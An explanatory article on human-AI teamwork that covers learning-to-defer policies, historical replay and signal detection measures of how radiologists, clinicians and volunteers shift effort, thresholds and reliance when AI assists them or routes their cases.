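# How experts change their judgments when AI assists them or routes their cases

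## Deferral systems and what they assume about the expert

Many experts, including doctors and fraud analysts, now work with AI models. Sometimes the model offers an opinion and the expert decides, and sometimes software settles some cases itself and passes the rest to the expert. Either way, the expert usually knows that a machine has already reviewed the material, and may therefore look less carefully, ask for more or less evidence, or rely on the machine's answer. These changes matter most when software decides which cases the expert gets, because designers usually build that software from decisions experts made before AI was introduced.

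A deferral policy is a rule that decides, for each case, whether the AI or a human expert answers. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes content moderation on large platforms in roughly these terms. An algorithm filters out the posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of online fraud, where a model settles most of the thousands of purchases that come in each day and analysts decide the hardest few, perhaps 5%.

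*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) lists three ways to divide the work: the AI predicts alone, the AI defers to an expert, or the AI and the expert decide jointly. AI advice on every case is a form of joint decision, since the expert sees a score or a suggested answer each time and then decides. Under a deferral policy, either the AI or the expert answers each case, and the expert may never learn what the AI would have answered. Leitão and colleagues point out that a classifier trained together with its deferral rule can specialise in the cases it keeps, which makes it useless as an adviser on the cases it hands over.

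Triage uses AI scores to sort cases into groups that get different amounts of human attention, such as two readers, one or none. Triage counts as deferral only if some group gets no reader and the AI's answer stands, because otherwise the AI decides no case by itself.

Products mix the three. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated a breast-screening system with two thresholds on the AI's score. If the score is below the lower threshold, the software fills in a normal report. Between the two, the radiologist reads the mammogram without any hint from the AI. Above the upper threshold, the radiologist also reads first, and the software shows a warning only if the radiologist found nothing suspicious.

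### The team's loss and the best rule

The simplest deferral policy sends a case to a person whenever the AI's confidence is low. Researchers call this rejection learning, and it assigns the same fixed penalty to every case the AI declines, regardless of who handles it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that this ignores the person's own strengths and weaknesses. For example, a model that detects melanoma may do badly on the non-pigmented kind, but if the doctor does even worse on that kind, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. They called their alternative learning to defer, and showed that rejection learning is the special case in which the expert does equally well on every example.

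The mathematics is short. Let x stand for what the AI can see of a case, y for the true answer and m for the expert's answer. A classifier h turns x into an answer. A second function r, the rejector, equals 1 when the case goes to the expert and 0 when the AI keeps it. Mozannar and Sontag write the team's loss as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E averages over all cases. Each wrong answer adds a loss of 1, whether the AI or the expert gave it, so L is the team's error rate.

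To find the best rule, take a single case x. If the AI keeps it, the most it can do is name the likeliest answer, and it is then right with some probability a(x). If the expert takes it, he or she is right with probability e(x) = P(m = y | x). The error is 1 − a(x) in one event and 1 − e(x) in the other. Nothing in the sum ties one case to another, so the smallest total comes from picking the smaller error each time:

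defer when e(x) ≥ a(x)

Because expert time costs money, designers can add a penalty c for each deferral, so that the system defers only when the expert's expected performance exceeds the AI's by at least c.

A deferral system does not need an expert who is better than the AI overall. Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants, with a second classifier standing in for the human decision-maker. They flipped 30% of the classifier's answers for defendants below the average age, which made it less accurate than the AI. The best combinations of the two still did better than either alone, because the AI learned to send the classifier fewer of the younger defendants.

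### An example with three groups of cases

Suppose that an office handles three kinds of case. The figures are invented.

| Group | Share of the work | AI is right | Unassisted expert is right | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 98% | 95% | AI |
| B | 20% | 76% | 80% | Expert |
| C | 10% | 70% | 85% | Expert |

The AI alone would be right on 68.6 + 15.2 + 7.0 = 90.8% of all cases, and the expert alone on 66.5 + 16.0 + 8.5 = 91.0%. The best rule leaves group A to the AI and defers groups B and C, which make up 30% of cases, to the expert. Its forecast accuracy is 68.6 + 16.0 + 8.5 = 93.1%, about two points above either the AI or the expert alone.

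The expert is more accurate than the AI by fifteen points in group C but by only four in group B. If the office counted each deferral as a twentieth of an error, group B would go back to the AI. The expert would then handle a tenth of the cases, and predicted accuracy would fall to 92.3%.

### Where the expert's accuracy comes from

The AI's column in the table comes from testing the model on cases with known outcomes, but filling in the expert's column requires a record of what experts decided. Mozannar and Sontag assume a dataset that gives the true answer and the expert's decision for each case. One way to use this data is to train two models, one to predict the true answer and one to predict whether the expert's decision was right, and then compare their confidence. They prefer a single network with one extra output that means "defer". Training always raises the output for the true answer,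 and it raises the "defer" output only on cases where the recorded expert was right. In use, the network defers when the "defer" output is at least as high as every other output.

This method requires a human decision on every training case, which most workplaces don't have. Mozannar and Sontag offer a partial remedy, which is to train a model to predict where a person would err. In an experiment with small photographs, they had human labels for only 5,000 images and used the model's predictions for 50,000 more. The resulting team was right on 96.3% of test images, against 95.1% for a baseline that compared confidence scores. Leitão and colleagues object that predicting the missing labels fails when the labelled cases are not a random sample. In fraud detection they never are, because analysts review the purchases on which the model is least sure. An office that already defers therefore cannot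 easily relearn its policy from its own logs. The records that best fit the method date from when experts still judged every case, which was generally before the AI arrived.

The same records are used to test the policy through historical replay, which estimates a human-AI team's accuracy by combining AI outputs with unassisted decisions recorded earlier. No expert works under the policy during the test. With an archive of 10,000 cases from the invented office, an evaluator would run the AI on all of them and apply the policy to each. For the 7,000 cases in group A, the evaluator would count the AI's correct answers, 6,860. For the other 3,000, the evaluator would look up the expert's recorded decisions and count 1,600 correct in group B and 850 in group C. The total is 9,310 correct, or 93.1%.

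Leibig and colleagues, several of them employees of the company that makes the system and paid for the study, ran a replay of this kind on German screening data. On 82,851 mammograms from two sites not used in training, a single radiologist had caught 87.2% of the cancers found by screening and correctly passed 93.4% of the healthy women. The AI alone did worse, with 84.6% and 91.3%. Combining the AI's confident answers with the radiologists' recorded decisions gave 89.8% and 94.3%, and the AI correctly cleared 63.0% of the exams as normal. Replay is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk, and it let the team test sixteen pairs of thresholds on the same archive. They acknowledged a limit, writing that treating the AI's confident answers as automatic let them avoid "hypothesising about and accounting for human–AI interactions", and they called for prospective studies to measure those interactions.

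Google's researchers took a similar route with CoDoC, a system that uses a diagnostic model's confidence score to decide whether to rely on the model or defer to clinicians. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tuned it on triples of score, biopsy result and recorded clinical decision, then applied it to archived mammograms of 25,856 British women from 2012 to 2015. They estimated that CoDoC would produce 25% fewer false alarms than the standard British procedure, in which two people read each mammogram and a third may arbitrate, with equal detection and 66% less work for clinicians. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical". Even these records, made without AI, show how people judged within one particular workflow, because the second British reader could see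 the first reader's opinion.

Replay can also be used to estimate the highest accuracy that routing could achieve. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of deciding whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of the photographs and the AI on 97.2%. Perfect routing between the two would have reached 99.4%, provided that the volunteers kept labelling as they had before.

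The loss function contains that proviso. The expert's answer m depends on the case and on the truth but not on the policy r, so e(x) is the same whether the expert sees every case or only those the AI defers. Madras and colleagues state the assumption when they describe the decision-maker as "a fixed, unknown black-box". Their experts were classifiers, and Mozannar and Sontag simulated most of theirs, so no one in those experiments could have reacted to the AI. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that most existing systems still treat expert behaviour as fixed.

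Bondi and colleagues tested on people the assumption that experts' past decisions predict how they will judge deferred cases, and found that it failed. Past decisions may be a fair guide if deferred cases reach the expert unmarked and look like any other case, and Leibig and colleagues hid the AI's opinion from the radiologist partly to avoid misleading them. But staff generally know when software has taken over most of the normal exams.

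### Why an expert's judgments change

The response shift is the difference between how an expert judges a case without AI and how the same expert judges it once AI assists them or routes their cases. It does not include changes of staff, which other methods address. For example, *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) adapts a deferral policy to a new expert using a few of that person's past decisions. Three other causes are easier to mistake for a response shift because they also make an expert's accuracy after deployment differ from their recorded accuracy.

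Fatigue lowers accuracy as a session goes on, with or without AI. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists at mammography workshops who correctly passed 82.74% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Their method lets the expert's chance of being right vary with time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) lets it vary with workload. Its simulated expert improves over the first deferred cases, peaks and then declines, so after the peak each deferral makes the next case more likely to be judged wrongly. The deferral policy therefore affects the expert's accuracy, but only through the amount of work it sends. The model leaves out what the expert knows or believes about the AI.

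A different mix of cases can change the expert's average accuracy even if every individual judgment stays the same. In the invented office, the expert was right on 91.0% of all cases, but the policy sends the expert only groups B and C, where recorded accuracy averages 81.7%. The average falls because the easy cases go elsewhere, but a manager who compared the two figures might conclude that the AI had made the expert careless.

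An expert who stops seeing routine cases for years may lose skill through lack of practice. This loss would build up slowly and would remain when someone switched the AI off, whereas a response shift can begin with the first case that arrives through the new system.

Isolating the response shift therefore requires comparing the same expert on the same cases, equally rested and equally practised, with and without the AI. Three things can change between those conditions. Effort is how hard the expert looks, for instance how long they spend on an image or how many documents they open. The threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, is the amount of evidence the expert requires before saying yes; a radiologist who raises it recalls fewer healthy women and misses more cancers. Reliance is how far the expert's final answer moves toward the AI's. An expert can rely on the AI only with some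 sign of its opinion, and in a deferral system any such opinion concerns cases where, according to the policy, the AI is no better than the expert.

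## Telling a change of threshold from a change of skill

Changes in effort, threshold and reliance on the AI all show up in the same count of right and wrong answers. A radiologist who becomes less accurate after the AI arrives may be making less effort or may have raised the threshold for calling a scan positive. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, gives one number for how well a judge can tell positive cases from negative ones and another for the judge's threshold.

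### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

In the theory, a judge's impression of a case is a point on a single scale from not at all suspicious to very suspicious. Scans of sick patients produce higher values on average than scans of healthy patients, but the two sets of values overlap because some healthy tissue looks odd and some tumours are faint. The radiologist sees only the value, so she has to pick a threshold, recall the patients above it and pass the rest.

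The hit rate H, also called the detection rate, is the share of sick patients above the threshold. The false alarm rate F is the share of healthy patients above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

In the simplest version, both sets of values follow bell curves (normal distributions) with the same spread. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the threshold. It is positive when the judge wants more evidence than the midpoint and negative when the judge is content with less. Both follow from the two rates:

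d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is 1 and z(16%) is −1. A radiologist who recalls 84% of patients with disease (H) and 16% of healthy patients (F) has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. If Φ is the inverse of z, then H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

A higher d′ is always better, but the best value of c depends on how common positive cases are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that a sick patient is β times as likely as a healthy one to produce the impression the radiologist has just formed. If a share p of all patients are sick, the odds that this one is sick are β × p/(1 − p). Recalling the patient is worthwhile when those odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary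 decision aids*, give the break-even point in this form:

β* = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With two equal bell curves, the threshold that matches β* is c* = ln β* / d′. If one patient in ten is sick and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, β* is 9 × 1/9 = 1 and c* is 0. The weights on the two errors should be the hospital's, though a reader who fears blame for a miss may use their own.

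### One reader in four states

In this invented example, software starts to mark scans for the radiologist with d′ = 2 and c = 0. A "normal" tag makes the radiologist want more evidence before calling a scan diseased, so c rises to +0.5. A flag for suspected disease lowers c to −0.5. In the last row of the table, the radiologist relies on the software and examines every scan less carefully, so d′ drops to 1.6 while c stays at 0. The last two columns show how often the radiologist is right when half of the patients are sick and when one in ten is.

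| State | d′ | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Right, half sick | Right, one in ten sick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | 2.0 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| "Normal" tag | 2.0 | +0.5 | 69% | 7% | 81% | 91% |
| Flag | 2.0 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 81% | 72% |
| Less effort | 1.6 | 0 | 79% | 21% | 79% | 79% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the radiologist's threshold or skill has changed. When half of the patients are sick, the tag and the flag each lower accuracy by three points, although the tag nearly doubles the misses and the flag nearly doubles the false alarms. Less effort lowers accuracy by five points, which would be hard to tell from three in a study of ordinary size. When one patient in ten is sick, the tag raises accuracy from 84% to 91%, even though the radiologist sends home 31% of the sick patients instead of 16%.

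The detection rate alone also can't show whether the threshold or the skill changed, because it falls both after the tag and after the loss of effort. The false alarm rate can, because it falls to 7% with the tag and rises to 21% with less effort. After the tag, the detection and false alarm rates have z values of 0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is still 2 and only c has changed. After the loss of effort, the z values are 0.8 and −0.8, so d′ has fallen to 1.6 and c is 0.

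A shift in c can be a sensible use of information from the AI. If a tagged patient's chance of disease really is about 4% instead of 10%, β* rises from 1 to about 2.7, and the best threshold is c = +0.5. Likewise, c = −0.5 is best for a flag that raises the chance to about 23%. If the tag carries no information, shifting to c = +0.5 is a mistake. Per 1,000 patients, it avoids 83 false alarms but adds 15 misses, which is worse overall when one miss counts as much as nine false alarms. A fall in d′ can be justified only by the time it saves.

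### A separate threshold for each verdict

The radiologist in the example uses one threshold for tagged scans and another for flagged scans. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this in 1985 as a general account of how people use automatic aids, and named it the contingent criterion model. After the aid classifies a case, the judge examines it with the same d′ as without the aid, but uses a lower threshold if the aid's output was positive and a higher one if it was negative. The best pair of thresholds comes from the formula for β*, with p now meaning the chance that a case is positive given the aid's output.

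*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology paper, sets out how to find the result for the pair:

H = H(aid) × Φ(d′/2 − c(yes)) + [1 − H(aid)] × Φ(d′/2 − c(no))

F = F(aid) × Φ(−d′/2 − c(yes)) + [1 − F(aid)] × Φ(−d′/2 − c(no))

Suppose the radiologist and the aid each have 84% hits and 16% false alarms, a d′ of 2.0. Suppose also that half of the cases are positive and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. After the aid says "yes", the odds of disease are 5.3 to 1, and the radiologist's best thresholds are −0.83 after "yes" and +0.83 after "no". Together the two reach about 90% hits and 10% false alarms, a d′ of 2.6. The extra 0.6 comes entirely from the aid, since the radiologist sees no better than before. A rise in assisted d′ therefore doesn't show that the person judged better, and it can hide that they have started to look less carefully.

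The possible gain is often small. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and a yes-or-no aid that both have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, they can reach at most 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. These figures are upper limits that assume the aid and the person err independently and the person moves the threshold by the right amount. Moving it too far for a weak aid can make the person do worse than when working alone. If the aid is strong, a person who moves the threshold too little does worse than the aid.

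### How far people move their thresholds

Laboratory experiments have mostly found that people shift their threshold in the right direction, but not far enough. Psychologists had already seen this when base rates or payoffs change, and they call it "sluggish beta". Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) call it "sluggish contingent cutoff" when an automated aid is involved.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports the fullest test, in three experiments with a total of 113 people at an Australian university. Participants played geologists sorting a fictional mineral by its main colour. They saw square images made of blue and orange dots, with one colour making up 52% of each image. Each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that gave its verdict first, and learned after every image whether the answer was right.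 The researchers told them that the aid was correct 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3.

The aid raised hit rates from about 82% to 90% and lowered false alarms from about 14% to 9%, a gain of 0.54 in d′. With the best thresholds, the gain would have been 0.69 larger. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model, the average threshold was −0.54 after a "yes" from the aid and +0.60 after a "no", against best values of −1.19 and +1.19. People shifted their thresholds about half as far as they should have, and would have done better to copy the aid every time. In two of the experiments the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, but this made no detectable difference, even when participants earned points for right answers.

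A shift in c after the aid's verdict does not prove that anyone moved a threshold. If the radiologist with d′ = 2 and c = 0 keeps the same standard but, after a "yes" from the aid, gives in to it in half of the disagreements, he or she will say yes to 92% of sick patients and 58% of healthy ones. The formulas then give c = −0.8 and d′ = 1.2, although only the radiologist's reliance on the aid has changed. Bartlett and McCarley also fitted a model in which people yield to the aid with some fixed probability, and it matched the data as closely as the contingent criterion model did. They prefer the threshold account, partly because the yielding model fitted only if participants' tendencies to yield were spread evenly from never to always. A better test would look at when people override the aid. A judge who uses thresholds overrides it mostly when his or her own evidence is strong, whereas one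 who yields at random overrides it as often on doubtful cases as on clear ones.

The gap between assisted performance and the best possible seems to grow as the aid gets better. Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and only the two better ones improved discrimination. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which following the aid would have helped most.

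People sometimes rely too much on an aid. Meyer and Kuchar describe simulated production tasks in which participants kept responding to a warning light that had no connection with the state of the machine. In an older experiment, people listened for a faint sound while a visual cue told them when it was likely. When the cue was highly valid, they seemed to stop attending to the sound, although the sound alone was still better evidence than the cue. The contingent criterion model leaves out this loss of effort because it holds d′ fixed. Meyer and Kuchar also cite data suggesting that people may examine a case more carefully after an alert than without one, in which case d′ depends on whether the aid gave an alert.

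Most of these participants were students or other volunteers working on artificial displays, often with feedback that radiologists don't get. The half-sized shift is therefore probably little more than a reasonable first guess for experts.

### Interfaces and alarm formats

The way software presents a recommendation can also move the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other readings. A fifth group got the tools but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But compared with the group that worked alone, c was lower by 0.19 with the recommendation by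 itself, by 0.34 with the explanation and by 0.21 with the tools, so people who saw a recommendation accepted themes on less evidence. In the group that had only the tools, c stayed close to that of the people who worked alone.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. Anyone who checks only accuracy would miss it, but whether it is a bias depends on base rates and costs, as with the "normal" tag. The baseline criterion was 1.16, which is very cautious, so even after the largest shift people required more evidence than a neutral judge would. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had higher d′ but did not differ in c. This is weak evidence about experts, because the participants were lay people and because knowledge could be unrelated to where the threshold sits but still affect how far the interface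 moves it.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared alarm formats in a simulated subway checkpoint. Students looked for knives, guns and scissors in X-ray images with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. One format used only "Danger" and "Safe", and another added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The 90% aid had a d′ of 2.56 by itself. Students using it had a d′ about 11% higher than that with the two-message format, but only 1.87 with the four-message format. Only six students worked at each level of reliability, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. Zhou analysed d′ and response times but not the criterion, so the cause is hard to determine. Zhou suggests that the finer grades added little information when the aid was almost always right, and that the ambiguous messages added stress and confusion. Students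 may instead have searched just as well but set poor thresholds for the middle messages.

Signal detection can also describe reliance on AI, if the question becomes whether the AI is right. A hit is then following correct advice, and a false alarm is following wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this to ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and doctors looking for lesions in colonoscopies. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and leaned towards keeping their own answer. This fits the dot experiments, and here some of the decisions were made by professionals.

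### When d′ and c mislead

Both formulas require the two bell curves to have equal spread, but their spreads often differ. An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected measured ROC curves from psychology and several practical fields. Plotted in z units, the curves were close to straight lines, as the theory predicts, but their slopes varied, whereas equal spread requires a slope of exactly 1.

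Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, showed how a change of threshold can look like a change of skill. They asked 31 certified airport screeners to judge some bags as they would at work, and to pass others only if they could recognise every object as harmless. The analysis excluded ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the rest, hits on familiar items rose from 79% to 90% and false alarms from 9% to 25%. By the standard formula, d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as if the screeners had become less skilled. But they looked at the forbidden items about as often as before, and the extra time they spent on each bag should have helped, if it had any effect.

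The likely reason is that forbidden items vary in difficulty, which makes their curve wider than the curve for harmless bags. A measure that allows for this uses the ratio s of the narrower spread to the wider one:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

With s = 0.6, a value from earlier studies, d_a barely changed, from 2.03 to 2.08. In a second experiment, s averaged 0.54, estimated from 122 screeners' confidence ratings. If s were 0.6 for the radiologist in the table, a flag that raised false alarms from 16% to 31% would raise hits to 90% instead of 93%, and d′ would appear to fall from 2 to 1.8 with no loss of effort. A "normal" tag would make d′ appear to rise.

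Averaging over judges causes a similar error. Suppose two radiologists both have d′ = 2, but one is strict (c = +1) and the other lenient (c = −1). Their average hit rate is 74% and their average false alarm rate is 26%, which give a d′ of 1.3 instead of 2. If AI makes some readers stricter and others more lenient, pooling their rates will make it look as if everyone has got worse. The remedy is to compute d′ and c for each person and then average. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) avoids the problem by using a single radiologist, chosen from twelve for being close to the median.

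The formulas also need a hit rate and a false alarm rate from the same kind of cases, judged by the same standard. Once software has sorted the work, most sick patients are among the flagged scans and most healthy ones are among the tagged scans. In the four-state example, the radiologist catches 93% of disease in flagged scans and raises false alarms on 7% of healthy patients in tagged scans. Combining those two figures gives a d′ of 3, although the radiologist's d′ is 2 in both groups. This problem arises in studies of radiologists who read AI-sorted mammograms.

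A deferral policy also changes which cases the radiologist sees. If the AI keeps the scans that look plainly normal, the healthy patients who still reach the radiologist are the ones who look a little ill, so the false alarm rate rises even though the radiologist's skill and threshold haven't changed. For this reason, Zhou left the experiment's third format, which hid every image the aid judged safe, out of the d′ comparison. *A theory of ROC analysis* keeps the full set of patients by counting every scan the AI rules out as a "no" and then recomputing the hit and false alarm rates. The results are correct for the radiologist and AI together if the radiologist would rate the remaining scans as before.

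The threshold may also shift when the mix of cases changes. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people given AI predictions decided whether two photographs showed the same face. They showed little bias when matching and non-matching pairs were equally common, but leaned considerably towards "match" when non-matching pairs were rare, although nobody had told them the proportions.

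Many workplaces lack the data for these calculations. An office that checks the truth only for the cases its experts reject can count its false alarms but not its misses, so it cannot compute H, d′ or c.

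## Telling people that the AI has deferred to them

Historical replay assumes that people judge a deferred case as they would with no AI in the workflow. Two teams have tested this assumption in experiments, where researchers know the right answer to every case and so can count misses as well as false alarms. After a message that the AI had deferred, online volunteers sorting wildlife photographs did better, but hospital clinicians left more conditions untreated.

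### Four messages about wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues used pictures from motion-triggered camera traps in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often trigger the cameras, so most pictures are empty. The AI scored each photograph for how likely it was to show an animal, and the system deferred when the score fell in a middle band, which happened for 1,297 of about 150,000 photographs. For the experiment, the team chose 80 of the deferred photographs, half with an animal and half without, so that the AI's own prediction was right on half of them, no better than chance.

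The 198 participants first learned what such pictures look like and practised on ten of them with the AI's help. Each then judged all 80 photographs. A photograph came with no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the note and the prediction. Each person saw 20 photographs in each of these four conditions. The team randomly assigned photographs to conditions in four different ways, so it is unlikely that one condition did well only because its pictures were easier.

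Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time with a note that the AI had deferred. The averages that Bondi and colleagues report imply about 56% with the AI's prediction alone and 59% with both, so the note improved accuracy and the prediction reduced it.

Showing the prediction lowered people's accuracy because they and the AI struggled with the same photographs. Without a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. A correct prediction therefore mostly confirmed what people already thought, while a wrong one more often came when people were unsure and could be swayed. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 points and wrong ones lowered it by 8.7, a net loss of 1.8 points with equal numbers of each. That probably overstates the harm in real use, because the AI was right on 57.7% of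 all the deferred photographs. With that mix, the same effects would lower accuracy by only about 0.7 points.

The gain from the note is harder to explain. Bondi and colleagues believe that participants took the pictures to be difficult and concentrated harder, but they recorded no response times. A lower threshold for reporting an animal could also have contributed. If participants had a neutral threshold and saw equal numbers of animals and empty scenes, the rise in accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9% corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.42 to about 0.61. But accuracy would rise by the same amount with d′ fixed at 0.61 if participants were very cautious without the note (c = +0.86), reporting an animal in only 29% of the pictures that contained one, and neutral with it. Some caution is plausible, since the volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti pictures erred mostly on those with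 animals. The threshold would have to move a very long way to explain the whole gain, however, so extra effort probably contributed. Hit and false alarm rates for each message would help to settle this, but Bondi and colleagues do not give them.

### Clinicians and withheld predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians in nine American states to decide how to treat patients, using written case histories, test results and chest X-rays. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous shortness of breath. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can each cause it, alone or together, and each has its own standard treatment. For every patient, the clinicians therefore judged the three conditions separately, rating how likely each was from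 0 to 100, and then chose which treatments to give.

Each of the 259 clinicians judged three patients without AI and then six with it. A random 125 of them saw the AI's score for all three conditions. The other 134 saw scores for some conditions and the message "the model defers to you" for others. Before continuing, these 134 had to choose the correct meaning of the message from three options. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not consider the condition present, and that they should make their own assessment.

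Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions (three for each of 45 patients) and let about a tenth of those 28 be correct, to imitate an imperfect deferral rule. No working system could choose this well, but the method separates people's reaction to the message from the quality of the rule behind it.

On these 28 conditions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the mostly wrong predictions, and 55% when they saw the deferral message. The difference between 55% and 62% was not significant. But with the message, clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that patients had, significantly more than the 31% without AI. False positives, meaning treatments for conditions that the patient did not have, stayed near 40%. When clinicians saw the predictions,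 they missed about as many conditions (41%) and had many more false positives (55%). Withholding the predictions therefore prevented the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment, which Jabbour and colleagues consider the more dangerous error in these patients.

The rise in missed treatments came almost entirely from the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice. Their rate of missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had used one. Clinicians may learn what a deferral means by using these tools. But the experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Jabbour and colleagues ran no significance tests on these subgroups because they were too small, and only 37 of the experienced clinicians saw deferral messages.

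The clinicians also rated how difficult each case was, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). The average was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all the predictions and 1.27 with deferral. The deferral message made cases seem only a tenth of a point harder than they did without AI. Clinicians still called most cases easy, even though they got more than a third of the decisions wrong.

### Did the clinicians lose skill or raise their threshold?

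Jabbour and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c. The last two columns apply the standard formulas to their averaged rates, so the values are rough. For treatment without AI, for example, the detection rate is 100% − 31% = 69%, and d′ is z(69%) − z(40%) = 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75.

| Decision | Condition | Detection rate | False positive rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment | No AI | 69% | 40% | 0.75 | −0.12 |
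| Treatment | Mostly wrong predictions shown | 59% | 55% | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| Treatment | Deferral message | 58% | 41% | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Diagnosis | No AI | 61% | 28% | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Diagnosis | Mostly wrong predictions shown | 56% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Diagnosis | Deferral message | 54% | 21% | 0.91 | 0.35 |

The same clinicians made the treatment and diagnosis decisions about the same patients, but the two kinds of decision seem to have changed in different ways. In the treatment rows, d′ falls from 0.75 to 0.43 and c barely moves, which suggests that clinicians became worse at telling who needed treatment. In the diagnosis rows, d′ stays around 0.9 and c rises by 0.2, which suggests that they could recognize disease just as well but wanted more evidence before naming one.

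The diagnosis rows deserve at least as much weight, because Jabbour and colleagues registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before they collected the data. Accuracy was 63% without AI and 62% with the deferral message, so by that measure the results don't contradict the assumption behind replay. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% and false positives fell from 28% to 21%, but neither change was significant.

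The fall in d′ for treatment is also uncertain. The 41% false positive rate has a confidence interval of 19% to 68%, and if the true rate were 33%, d′ would be 0.64. Pooling clinicians' responses could also explain some of the fall, if the message made some clinicians stricter and others more lenient. The rise in misses is therefore the best-supported finding, though it is unclear how much came from lower skill and how much from a higher threshold.

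### What an expert can infer from a deferred case

An expert who knows how the AI system works can learn something from a deferral, even though the deferral message adds nothing to the scan or the case history.

Suppose that 10,000 scans hold 60 cancers, a rate of 0.6%. The AI clears 6,000 scans, which contain 3 of the cancers, and sends the other 4,000 to a radiologist. Those hold 57 cancers. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a scan shows cancer, given that the radiologist received it:

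P(cancer | sent on) = P(sent on | cancer) × P(cancer) ÷ P(sent on) = 0.95 × 0.006 ÷ 0.40 = 1.4%

For a cleared scan, the same rule gives 0.05 × 0.006 ÷ 0.60 = 0.05%. A scan that reaches the radiologist is therefore 2.4 times as likely to show cancer as an average scan, and about 28 times as likely as a cleared one.

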